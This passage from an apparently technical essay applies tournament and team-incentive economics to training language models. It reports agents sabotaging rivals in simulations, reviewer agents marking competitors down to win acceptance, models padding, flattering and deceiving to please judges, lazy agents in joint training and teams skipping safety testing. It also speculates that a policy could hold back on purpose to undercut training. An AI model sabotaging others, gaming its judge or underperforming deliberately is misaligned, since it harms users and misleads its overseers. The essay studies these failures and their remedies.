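Experiments with deployed agents provide a different kind of evidence, because these models are already trained, receive their goal in a prompt, and do nothing that changes their parameters. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) had five small open-weight models try to survive for 30 simulated days. The models use energy for every token they write and gain it by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own energy in the competitive version and the whole group's energy in the cooperative version.

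One experiment added a sabotage action that let an agent spend 10 units to make one of the day's jobs worthless to anyone who attempted it. Agents used it four times across all the runs, and all four uses were by Qwen3-8B in the competitive version.

This low figure is only weak reassurance, because the agents could sabotage one another but had little to gain from it. Their goal was to have a lot of energy, not more than the others, and spoiling a job added nothing to the saboteur's own supply. Hansen and colleagues did find milder self-serving behaviour. Before each decision, the agents could recommend actions to one another. In the competitive version, they more often steered several others towards the same job, where those who solved it would have to split the reward, while leaving themselves out of it.

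Sabotage was much more common in a simulation where reviewers could gain from it. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 50 language-model agents submit papers to an imaginary conference and review each other's work. The conference accepted the top 27%, so a low score for a rival could free a place. Reviewers could mark a rival's paper two levels below their honest score. Those acting alone did so in 11% to 20% of cases, depending on the model and the rules.

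The gain from sabotage was still small, because a freed place might go to any of the rejected papers. It was larger for members of a five-agent ring who were told to maximise the ring's acceptances, since a place for any member counted. Sharing rewards with only part of a group can therefore encourage its members to sabotage outsiders. Ring members running on a DeepSeek model did so in 75% to 80% of cases, and those running on a Qwen model in about 30%.

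However, the payoffs don't explain all of the sabotage. When Li and colleagues told ring members to count only their own papers, DeepSeek members still sabotaged 39% of the time, compared with 12% for non-members. Simple numerical agents with the same goal showed no such effect. Finished models may have picked up a habit of favouring their own side, which the economic model does not include. A model could bring the same habit into training, where updates would only have to reinforce it.

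### Competing on what the judge overvalues

A contestant can also waste effort without sabotaging the rival. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention employees who spend time trying to influence the boss who decides on promotions. They distinguish sabotage from cheating, in which a contestant falsifies its own performance. The equivalent in training is a response with more of some feature that the judge overrates, such as length, confidence or flattery.

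Suppose padding an answer lowers its real quality from 10 to 9, but the judge favors length and scores it 11, so it beats a plain answer. If the policy pads every answer, it still ties with itself, but each answer has a real quality of 9. This resembles the sabotage example, but the remedies work quite differently. The table shows how one act of padding or sabotage changes the reward under three reward schemes.

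| What earns the reward | Sabotage | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's own score | −1 | +1 |
| Its lead over the other sample | +2 | +1 |
| The total score of both samples | −4 | +1 |

Sabotage increases the reward only when the reward depends on a comparison, whereas padding increases it in every row because the judge scores padded answers too high. Separate scoring and shared rewards therefore don't prevent padding, which also requires no access to the rival.

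Competition can still make the problem worse as a policy improves. Suppose the judge's scores for plain answers have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge gives padded answers an extra point. A padded answer then beats a plain one 76% of the time. If training makes the answers more alike and the standard deviation falls to 0.25, the padded answer wins more than 99% of the time, because the extra point now outweighs almost any difference in quality.

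Answer length is such a well-known case that the AlpacaEval benchmark offers win rates adjusted for it. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes worse habits in models trained to win over audiences in three settings, including sales and social media. Small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception, disinformation and harmful rhetoric. The audiences acted as judges and rewarded some behavior that the developers did not want.

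Misaligned behaviour may not require a rival, though that research attributes it to competition in its title and framing. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training a model only on how far it shifts people's beliefs also substantially increases misaligned behaviour. The paper's explanation is that the reward favours whatever moves beliefs most, whether or not the method is acceptable. This matches the first row of the table, where padding is rewarded even without another contestant.

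The same study tested several remedies. The best results came from combining explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded people. The combination made the models both better behaved and more persuasive, so correcting what the judge rewards does not necessarily weaken the model.

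## Free-riding and collusion among samples

Rewarding each sample for the whole group's quality removes the gain from sabotage. But when firms pay workers this way, each worker can do less and still benefit from the others' effort. Workers paid by rank have less chance to do that, but they may agree to all put in less effort.

### Ten workers who share what they make

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed teams in which only the joint product can be observed, not each worker's effort. Suppose ten workers each choose an effort e at a cost of e²/2, and the team's product is the sum of their efforts. Each unit of effort adds 1 to the product, and the marginal cost of effort is e, so the efficient effort is 1. If the workers share the product equally, each receives only a tenth of what their effort adds but bears its full cost. Each therefore stops at an effort of 0.1, and the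 team's product falls from 10 to 1.

When all ten workers cut their effort from 1 to 0.1, each worker's payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.095. But a worker who cuts effort to 0.1 while the other nine stay at 1 gets 0.905, so each has a reason to break a promise to work hard unless something enforces it.

Dividing the product differently doesn't solve the problem. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof. If one worker slacks off slightly and the product falls by 0.01, that worker saves about 0.01 in effort and must lose at least that much pay to be deterred. The employer can't tell who slacked, so all ten workers must lose at least 0.01 each. Total pay would have to fall by at least 0.10, but the product to be shared has fallen by only 0.01.

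Holmstrom's solution is to let an outsider keep some of the product. For example, the firm could pay each worker 0.6 if the product reaches 10 and nothing otherwise. Each worker then gains 0.1 after subtracting effort, but gets nothing by slacking. However, everyone slacking is also an equilibrium, because no worker can reach the target alone. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that such contracts may fail when workers dislike risk.

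When workers share pay, they can free-ride on each other's effort. Paying by rank is appealing partly because it avoids this, since a worker who moves ahead receives the whole difference between the prizes. But the employer must then be able to tell who produced more. Holmstrom argues that this information is the only reason to compare workers, and that competition in itself is worthless.

### Ten samples that share a reward

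Suppose ten samples from one policy each receive the group's average score. A sample that improves by 1 point raises its own reward by only 0.1, just like the worker, so its push on the parameters is a tenth as strong. But all ten samples push on the same parameters, so together they give the full push. The workers' incentives don't add up this way, because each worker controls a separate effort.

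Samples also have no effort to save, but a developer could recreate Holmstrom's problem by sharing the reward for quality while penalizing each sample for its own length. Let e now be the amount of checking in a response, which adds e to its quality and incurs a length penalty of e²/2. The update treats the other nine samples as fixed, so a sample's reward rises by a tenth of the quality it adds but falls by the whole penalty. Training settles at e = 0.1, or at e = 1 if the software averages the penalty over the group as well. The developer can make this fix without observing effort, because the software already has both the quality reward and the length penalty.

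### Good rewards for bad responses

The closest thing to free-riding in group training arises when a policy is trained to get at least one good answer in several tries, which is a common goal. The simplest way to do this is to give every sample in a group the group's best score, so a bad response earns a high reward whenever a good one is in its group. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call this hitchhiking in *RSPO*. Their method, risk-seeking policy optimisation, is unrelated to the self-play method of Tang and colleagues with the same abbreviation.

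Suppose the policy answers correctly 20% of the time and a group has four samples. A correct response always gets a reward of 1. A wrong response gets 1 if any of the other three is correct, which happens 49% of the time. This reward for wrong responses works like a baseline, so on average only the gap of 0.51 in favour of the correct response matters. The gap is the right size because it equals the chance that the other three all fail, which is the only case where a correct response changes the group's result.

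The plain method is therefore correct on average, and the RSPO paper derives it as the policy gradient for the group's best score. But it is noisy, because each response's reward depends on how good the other responses in its group happen to be.

RSPO removes much of this luck. With right-or-wrong answers, it gives wrong responses zero and correct ones a weight of

k(1 − w)^(k−1)

where k is the group size and w is the policy's chance of answering correctly. The software estimates the second factor by drawing more than k responses and working out how often a correct one would have had only wrong companions. With graded scores, the weight depends on how much a response raises the best score, on average, when it joins k − 1 others. For the earlier scores of 9, 6, 5 and 4, with groups of two, these average gains are 4, 1, 0.33 and 0. Under the plain method, the response that scored 4 would get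 a reward of 9 if the software paired it with the best one.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose training can adjust only the odds of a correct answer, which now has a 20% chance, and each update uses 16 responses to one prompt. The plain method divides the responses into groups of k. The correct update is the slope of a group's chance of success, and the typical error is the standard deviation of the actual update around that slope.

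| Group size k | Average reward for a wrong response, plain method | Correct push | Typical error, plain method | Typical error, RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

With groups of eight, about 42% of the plain method's updates make correct answers less likely. RSPO's updates never do so in this example.

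The experiments fit this explanation. Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks. RSPO beat the plain method on all five, and the plain method did worse as k rose from 2 to 4 to 8. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves a more general result for systems of several agents, including separately trained ones. A shared reward gives every agent the correct update on average, but the randomness in the other agents' outputs adds noise to each update. Measuring an agent's own contribution by subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on its output can help only by reducing this noise. In the paper's experiments with nine agents, such a signal learned faster than the shared reward and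 tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, there was no clear difference.

They also show that rewarding only the winner is worse in one respect, because it biases training. Suppose two agents both give correct answers, and the system uses the first agent's answer 80% of the time and the second's 20% of the time. The first agent adds nothing, because the system would have succeeded without it, but its average reward is 0.8. Its training therefore favours being chosen even when this only displaces an equally good answer. More samples would average out the noise in a shared reward, but they would not correct this bias.

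*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) objects that a shared final reward gives an agent the same signal even when the agent contributes little or does harm. This is true of any single update, but over many updates harmful behaviour coincides with lower rewards, and training discourages it.

### Lazy agents

Some jointly trained models end up with one agent that contributes almost nothing. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, in which one model alternates between two roles. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors the work, and a "reasoning" agent carries it out. The two roles share parameters and the reward for the final answer.

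After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or repeated what its partner had written. The researchers measured its influence by hiding each step from the model and recording how much the prediction of the next step changed. This influence fell almost to zero during training. The system's score on MATH500, a set of math problems, slipped from 75.0 before training to 74.4 afterwards.

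Neither role saves effort by being idle. Zhang, Li and colleagues trace the laziness to the training formula, which divides the update for each attempt by its number of turns, much as GRPO can divide an update by a response's number of tokens. This unintentionally favors shorter exchanges when the answer is right, because each turn receives more reinforcement. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent tended to have fewer turns, so they benefited from this bias.

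Dividing by the number of turns gives short failures a larger penalty than long ones, although the paper argues the opposite. The formula therefore favours short attempts only when they succeed.

Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The full remedy, Dr. MAMR, also rewards steps that influence the next one and teaches the reasoning agent to discard earlier work and start again when that helps. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.4 with Dr. MAMR, compared with 52.0 for ReMA and 55.1 for a single agent trained with GRPO. Restoring the division lowered the score on one benchmark, OlympiadBench, from 52.3 to 47.9. Leaving out the reward for influence lowered it to 45.3.

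Some of the remaining laziness may occur because extra effort doesn't raise the reward, as with careless answers that the judge can't detect. If the planner has already solved the problem, a blank reply gets the same reward as a careful one.

### Agreeing to try less

The two workers in the original numerical example each expect 0.46 in equilibrium, but would each get 0.50 if both stopped trying. *The Trouble with Tournaments* (Dye, 1984) included this kind of collusion in an early list of the weaknesses of rank-based pay.

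An agreement to stop trying is hard to keep if the workers meet only once. When one stops, the other does best with an effort of about 0.28, which wins 58% of the time and gives a payoff of 0.54, about 0.04 more than if both stop. In repeated contests, the rival can respond to cheating by competing normally from then on, and the cheat then gets about 0.04 less in every later contest than if both had kept the agreement. The agreement can therefore hold if there is always at least a 50% chance of another contest.

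The workers could also agree that the winner will secretly give half the prize to the loser, so neither has a reason to win. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of research on incentives, explains why competitive pay is especially vulnerable to such deals. Each worker's effort hurts the other, so both gain by cutting back together. Under shared pay, effort helps the other worker, and close cooperation can make the team work harder.

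Real workers seem to hold back for each other's sake. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, found that the average fruit picker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates than under relative pay. Under relative pay, the pickers worked less hard than purely selfish rivals would have but harder than if they had colluded perfectly, and they held back only when they could monitor each other. However, in experiments by Hannan, Towry and Zhang, described in Goizueta Business School's *Tournament strategies*, monitoring could strengthen either collusion or competition, depending on workplace culture.

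A policy's copies look like ideal colluders. They always behave alike, and each wins half the time however good the policy is. With a KL penalty, they would even benefit from colluding. In the earlier calculation with β = 0.1, self-comparison moved the policy away from the reference, at a penalty of 0.27 per copy. If both copies had stayed at the reference policy, they would have won just as often without a penalty.

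Ordinary training does not move towards this joint gain, because the update holds one copy of the policy fixed. Against a copy fixed at the reference policy, better responses win more often, and at first the extra wins outweigh the penalty. A sample that beats its group is like a worker who breaks the agreement, except that no rival punishes it. Training makes similar responses more common, so the next group is better on average. A policy that anticipated the update when choosing its outputs could change this by holding back in every sample, which would leave training nothing better to reinforce.

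### Shared duties among finished models

Models that work in teams after training can free-ride in Holmstrom's sense if their instructions give them a private cost. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent could answer its own question for 0.35 points or pay a fee to discover a danger threatening another agent's decision. Helping made the team succeed, but the helper received only a share of the reward. With a fee of 0.10 points, an agent earned more by helping than by answering its own question only if its share exceeded 45%.

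Three of the five models in this test switched between helping and not helping close to the predicted point as the fee and the share varied. Nemotron-3 Ultra, for example, helped in none of 405 decisions just below that point and in 404 of 405 just above it. But Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where doing so lost it points, even though it could calculate the payoffs perfectly. Its written reasons sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to the other agent's safety. So not every model behaves like Holmstrom's worker, even when the prompt includes a private cost.

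Teams can also neglect a shared duty even when no agent loses anything by doing it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A team had one project manager and eight programmers, all with the same goals and no individual rewards.

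The task was to write a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, and the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

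Agents in teams usually kept to their assigned parts. They were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. This does not prove that the behaviours caused the advantage, and the model that labelled them had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels.

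The result was less clear on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17 points. The same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Holmstrom would change how the team is paid, but these agents weren't paid. The most effective change was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to edit anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents, while telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible did not.

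## How the prize schedule rewards risk

Most of the economists' predictions about effort, shirking and collusion assume that effort is a burden to the contestant, but their prediction about risk doesn't. If only first place wins a prize, finishing second is no better than finishing last, so a contestant can gain by trading a reliable performance for one that is usually worse and occasionally excellent. Nobody has to choose the risk, because training makes a risky kind of response more common if it wins more first prizes.

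### The expected prize at each rank

Suppose a group has n contestants and the prize for place k is v_k. A contestant who beats a random rival with probability q finishes in place k by beating n − k of the rivals and losing to the other k − 1. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, add up the prizes, each multiplied by the chance of winning it:

Φ(q) = sum over k from 1 to n of (n−1 choose k−1) × q^(n−k) × (1 − q)^(k−1) × v_k

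The first factor counts the ways to pick which rivals finish ahead. With prizes that total 1, three schedules have simple formulas:

- In a pair where the winner gets 1, Φ(q) = q.
- If only the best of n gets paid, Φ(q) = q^(n−1).
- If all but the worst share the prize equally, Φ(q) = (1 − (1 − q)^(n−1))/(n − 1).

Evenly spaced prizes, which *ArenaRL* uses, give a straight line for a group of any size, because a contestant's average prize is then proportional to the number of rivals it beats. The table compares the schedules for groups of four.

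| Chance of beating a random rival | Only the best gets paid | Evenly spaced prizes | All but the worst share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.729 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

One response is steady and always beats half its rivals. Another is risky, with an even chance of beating 10% or 90% of them. When only the best response wins a prize, the risky one earns 0.37 on average and the steady one 0.125. With evenly spaced prizes, both earn 0.25. When all but the worst share the prize, the risky one earns 0.21 and the steady one 0.29. A prize schedule that gets steeper towards the top therefore rewards risk, and one that flattens out penalises it.

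The same curve applies to training when the developer rewards responses by rank. The update holds the policy behind the other n − 1 samples fixed, so a response's average prize is Φ(q), where q is the share of that policy's responses it beats. Training reinforces the response if Φ(q) is above the average prize of 1/n and discourages it if below. GRPO's division by the standard deviation only rescales the curve, because every group without ties has the same prizes and therefore the same average and standard deviation. In a group of four where only the best response gets a prize, the winner's advantage is 1.73 and each loser's is −0.58. If all but the worst share the prize equally, each winner's advantage is 0.58 and the loser's is −1.73.

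When GRPO uses scores instead of ranks, it follows Φ(q) = q only for groups of two samples, because in larger groups its advantages also depend on how far apart the scores are.

### A gamble that takes over groups of four

Suppose a policy has two ways to answer. The steady way always scores 50. The gamble scores 60 with probability 0.4 and 40 otherwise, for an average of 48. The policy samples four responses at a time, only the best one gets a prize, and the software breaks ties at random.

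If one sample gambles and the other three are steady, the gamble wins 40% of the time and each steady sample wins 20% of the time. Training therefore makes gambles more common, and the table shows that they still win more often than steady samples at every stage.

| Share of gambles | Expected prize, steady | Expected prize, gamble | Average quality | Expected best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
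| Near 0% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 25% | 0.22 | 0.34 | 49.5 | 53.4 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 48.5 | 57.2 |
| Near 100% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 48.0 | 57.4 |

Even when nearly every sample is a gamble, a single steady response wins only if the other three samples all fail, which happens 22% of the time. That is below the 25% it would need to become more common.

Whether this result is bad depends on how people use the model. Someone who draws four answers and can reliably pick the best gains more than 7 points, while someone who takes the first answer loses 2.

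The same two options lead to the opposite result under other prize schedules. In pairs, the gamble loses to a steady response 60% of the time, so training removes it. Training also removes it in groups of four with evenly spaced prizes. The same happens when every response except the worst shares the prize, because a lone gamble would finish last 60% of the time.

The gamble in this example is only slightly worse than the steady option, but a much worse one could also spread. Among three steady rivals, any gamble that wins more than a quarter of the time will begin to spread, however badly it does when it fails. For example, an option that scores 51 with probability 0.26 and zero otherwise averages only about 13, but it would still begin to spread.

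### A gamble that takes over pairs

Pairwise comparison neither rewards nor penalizes risk in ranks, but the size of a loss still doesn't affect the result. Suppose the steady option scores 0, and a gamble scores +1 with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise. The gamble averages −39.4, but it beats the steady option 60% of the time, and two gambles are evenly matched. Gambles therefore have the higher win rate whatever the mix of gambles and steady responses, and without a KL penalty training continues until every response is a gamble.

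Using scores in GRPO solves only part of this problem, even though scores record the loss of 100. If one sample in a group of four gambles and the others score 0, its advantage is +1.73 when it succeeds and −1.73 when it fails, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference. The gamble's average advantage is +0.35, so gambling spreads when it is rare. The size of the loss starts to matter when a group contains two gambles and one of them fails. The failure then gets −1.73, while the success gets 0.59, barely more than the 0.57 that each steady sample gets. These effects balance when about 44% of responses are gambles, which gives responses an average quality of −17.5. Vojnovic and Yun found that GRPO follows the average score in very large groups, so the gamble would disappear there.

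### Luck that the policy cannot learn away

In both examples, the policy can change how often it gambles but not how the gamble turns out, because the variation comes from outside luck, such as tomorrow's share prices or a mistake by the judge. If the good and bad results came from different responses, the variation would be sampling variation, and the policy could learn to produce only the good ones.

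Suppose the gamble in the groups of four is an unusual method of proof, and the attempts that score 60 contain different steps from those that score 40. Training reinforces the first kind and discourages the second until the policy scores 60 every time, so its average and its best of four are both 60. In the pairs example, the policy would end up scoring +1 every time. Without a penalty, any schedule that gives a larger prize for a higher rank has the same result, because the best response has the highest expected prize against every frozen policy.

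The distinction depends on what the policy can recognise when it writes. A proof's text determines whether it is correct, but a policy facing a new problem may not know which method will work. If the unusual method succeeds on 40% of problems and the policy can't predict which ones, the result is effectively random to it. Once it learns which problems suit the method, it can keep the successes and avoid many of the failures.

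A simple experiment shows that a taste for risk can help when all the variation is sampling variation. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, gave a policy 100 possible actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action earned 1.0, but the policy started out concentrated on a separate peak worth 0.6. Instead of the average reward, they maximised

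(1/λ) × log(average of exp(λ × reward))

When λ is close to zero, the objective is the ordinary average reward. As λ grows, it approaches the highest reward the policy can get. With λ at zero, the policy stayed at a reward of 0.6, and with λ at 4 or more, it found the action worth 1.0.

A larger λ magnifies rare successes. If the policy nearly always earns 0.6, a sample that earns 1.0 has an ordinary advantage of 0.4, but with λ = 4 its advantage is about 0.99. Jiang and colleagues also prove that an ordinary update can make the best action less likely when a mediocre but above-average action draws probability away from it. A large enough λ prevents this, though raising it further eventually slows learning.

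The same objective is dangerous when the variation comes from outside luck. If we divide the scores in the groups of four by 100, so that the steady option earns 0.5, any λ above about 4.1 favours the gamble. Setting λ to 5 would lead one policy to the best action and another to a permanently worse average.

*Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated trading task in which luck comes from a market the policy can't control. The policy divided money among several assets, including one with a high yield and occasional heavy losses. One version trained on the average result, measured by the logarithm of final wealth. Another trained on the average of the worst 20% of results.

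| | Trained on the average | Trained on the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the high-yield asset | 70.2% | 16.0% |
| Share in the hedge | 15.1% | 59.2% |
| Average return | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| Runs that lost money | 35.3% | 0.5% |
| Runs that lost more than 10% | 34.2% | 0% |

The policy could not learn to hold the risky asset only in good runs, so it had to accept or avoid the whole gamble. The version trained on the average accepted the losses because the asset paid well enough the rest of the time, not because it sought risk. A schedule that rewards only the best result would give the policy even less incentive to avoid those losses.

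### Contestants who choose their own luck

In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers can't change how much luck affects their output. Later economists modeled contestants who can, and found two quite different reasons for them to change it.

Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, extended Lazear and Rosen's contest so that workers influence both the average and the spread of their output. In the only equilibrium, workers take too much risk and make little effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) describes the mechanism. The players first choose high risk, which makes differences in effort matter less to who wins, so both can then reduce their effort.

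In the original numerical example, doubling the standard deviation of luck halves effort but raises each worker's expected payoff from 0.46 to 0.49. This is the worst combination for the firm, which *Grind or Gamble?*, an experimental study of the same choice, describes as low average performance with a high spread. Contestants reach it when they can add variance at no cost.

Neither the low effort in Hvide's model nor his explanation for the risk applies to a policy's samples, because they have no effort cost to save. Two equal workers each win half the time however widely their luck varies, so they gain from risk only by saving effort. Even if the developer adds a length or KL penalty, the update does not reward the policy for making future improvement less worthwhile for the frozen copy.

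Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the worker with the "most moderate" output, which can support high effort and low risk. The same rule would probably do harm in training. With three samples and a prize for the middle one, Φ(q) = 2q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half, so training would favour responses near the policy's current median and discourage both exceptionally good and exceptionally bad ones.

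The second reason to take risks is the shape of the prize schedule. Kim and colleagues let each player choose an effort and then add any random noise that averages zero, as long as output can't fall below zero. Without the option to add noise, the best schedule depends on how the burden of effort grows. If each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, paying only the winner produces the least effort. This is because unequal prizes lead players to vary their effort in pursuit of a top prize, and high effort is disproportionately burdensome.

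Adding noise lets them get the same variation more cheaply. With rising marginal costs, each player settles on one level of effort x, which satisfies

x × C′(x) = 1/n

The prize schedule does not appear in this equation, so it affects only the noise, not effort. Players spread out their output until the expected prize rises in a straight line with output, because then no further fair gamble can raise a player's expected prize.

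For example, suppose four players compete for prizes that total 1, and effort x lowers a player's payoff by x²/2. Each player's effort is then 0.5 under every prize schedule. Solving Kim and colleagues' formula for the distribution of output gives the following results.

| Prize schedule | Average output | Median output | Standard deviation | Expected best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best gets paid | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
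| Evenly spaced prizes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| All but the worst share | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

If only the best output wins a prize, most outputs are poor and a few are very good, whereas a prize for every output except the worst makes most of them fairly good and a few poor.

According to the 2023 draft, paying only the winner maximises expected effort whatever the shape of the cost function, apart from some technical conditions. In the later version, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) limit this to a wide variety of cost functions, including those whose marginal cost changes direction once. When marginal costs rise, paying only the winner does as well as any other schedule but no better. The effect on spread is a better guide to training because it requires only Φ, whereas the conclusion about effort requires a private cost.

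Their players take only fair gambles, in which the noise averages zero and so can't lower expected output. Training doesn't restrict a policy to fair gambles, which is why both gambles in the earlier examples could spread while making average quality worse.

People respond to the schedule in roughly this way. Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Winning ways*, ran a laboratory contest in which participants drew a distribution of possible scores on a screen, with almost any shape but a fixed average. Participants took more risk when the schedule favoured the top places more strongly. They chose distributions with a few very high scores when the top prizes were much larger, and with a few very low scores when only the lowest places lost out. Adding contestants without adding winners also increased the spread.

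In theory, enlarging a contest while keeping the same proportion of winners should also increase the spread, but Fang and colleagues found no evidence of this. Scores did cluster around a few levels, as predicted, and none of the study's statistically significant results contradicted the theory.

Many earlier models allowed participants only symmetric risks. Those models typically predict that contestants take the maximum risk if fewer than half of them win and no risk if more than half do. When participants can choose the shape of their risk freely, even a small change in the prizes changes how much risk they take. In an experiment reported in *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016), people took more risk when a smaller proportion of them could win, which is consistent with the predicted direction.

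### Training for the best of several attempts

Developers sometimes want the risk, because a user who can check answers with an automatic test can draw many attempts and keep one that passes. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Ordinary training can raise the success rate of single attempts while lowering the chance of success within many attempts. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with GRPO. Success in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but success within 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The model had become more confident and its answers less varied, so it almost never produced some correct solutions that had previously been rare.

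One solution is to make the training objective match the way people will use the model. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, consider a system that draws N responses and keeps the best. They multiply each response's advantage by

N × q^(N−1)

where q is the share of the policy's responses that score lower. This is N times the expected prize in a contest that pays only the best of N. They derive it with an approximation that ignores some of the effects of one response's probability on the others.

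Suppose a response joins N − 1 others, each with probability q of scoring lower. One extra point raises the group's best score only if all the others score lower, which has probability q^(N−1). This is also the winner-take-all prize for a response at that rank. In a tournament that prize is the whole reward, but in this training it is only the value of one more point, and a response's total value is the sum of these amounts over all the points it scores.

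Parmas and colleagues generalise this to other ranks. Their method, OrderGrad, released in June 2026, sorts the rewards in a group and lets the developer assign a weight to each place. Putting all the weight on first place trains for the best of the group, equal weights train for the average, and weight on the lowest places produces the cautious trader described above. In their formula, how much each part of the output distribution counts towards the objective is the group size times Φ, with the weights in place of prizes.

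The two gambles fare differently now that distance counts. In the first example, training for the true best of four would settle at about 92% gambles instead of 100%, because an occasional 50 helps when every gamble fails. The expected best would be 57.5, slightly above what the tournament reaches. In the second example, training for the best of two would settle at about 4% gambles. The tournament in pairs went to 100% because losing by 100 counted the same as losing by 1.

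For right-or-wrong answers, training for the best of N gives correct responses the same weight as the RSPO method, which prevents hitchhiking. This weight falls quickly as the policy improves. The next table compares this weight with the one from an objective that averages the top two of four.

| Current chance of success | Average reward | Best of four | Top two of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2.05 | 1.79 |
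| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training for the best of four almost stops improving the policy on a problem once it solves that problem 80% of the time, because four attempts will then nearly always include a success. Someone who draws only one attempt would still benefit from further improvement. Rewarding the top two attempts preserves more of the incentive to improve on problems that the policy solves about half the time.

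Parmas and colleagues tested these objectives on two Qwen models. They trained the models on mathematics problems with eight responses each, then drew 1,024 responses per problem on five benchmarks. The table gives the average success rates.

| Training objective | Qwen3-4B, 1 attempt | Qwen3-4B, 256 attempts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 1 attempt | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.0% | 76.4% | 22.4% | 77.2% |
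| GRPO | 41.1% | 71.9% | 42.3% | 77.6% |
| Best of two | 40.3% | 78.1% | 41.9% | 77.9% |
| Best of four | 35.9% | 78.5% | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| Best of six | 31.9% | 76.8% | 33.1% | 79.3% |
| Top two of four | 41.5% | 81.0% | 40.6% | 79.8% |
| Top two of six | 37.0% | 81.2% | 39.9% | 80.2% |

When only the best sample in a group was rewarded, larger groups steadily lowered the success rate on a single attempt. On the smaller model, training for the best of six left that rate barely above the starting model's. The gain from many attempts changed less regularly with group size, and on both models it was smaller for the best of six than for the best of four.

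This doesn't necessarily mean that the models learned to gamble. When the objective is the best of six and there are eight responses, a problem gives no signal once three responses are correct, because any six must then include a correct one. Jiang and colleagues cite this loss of signal as one reason such methods can hold back single-attempt accuracy. The top-two objective delays the loss. On the smaller model, the top two of four matched GRPO with one attempt and beat it by 9 points with 256. On the larger model, it scored 1.7 points lower than GRPO with one attempt and 2.2 points higher with 256. All these runs also divided by the group's standard deviation, so the weights in the previous table describe them only approximately.

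Programming results show a similar trade-off. Bagirov and colleagues measured the share of tests that the best program passed on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. Compared with GRPO using the same number of updates per batch, their best-of-several objective raised this share from 70.1% to 71.8% with 128 attempts but lowered it from 40.1% to 37.0% with a single attempt.

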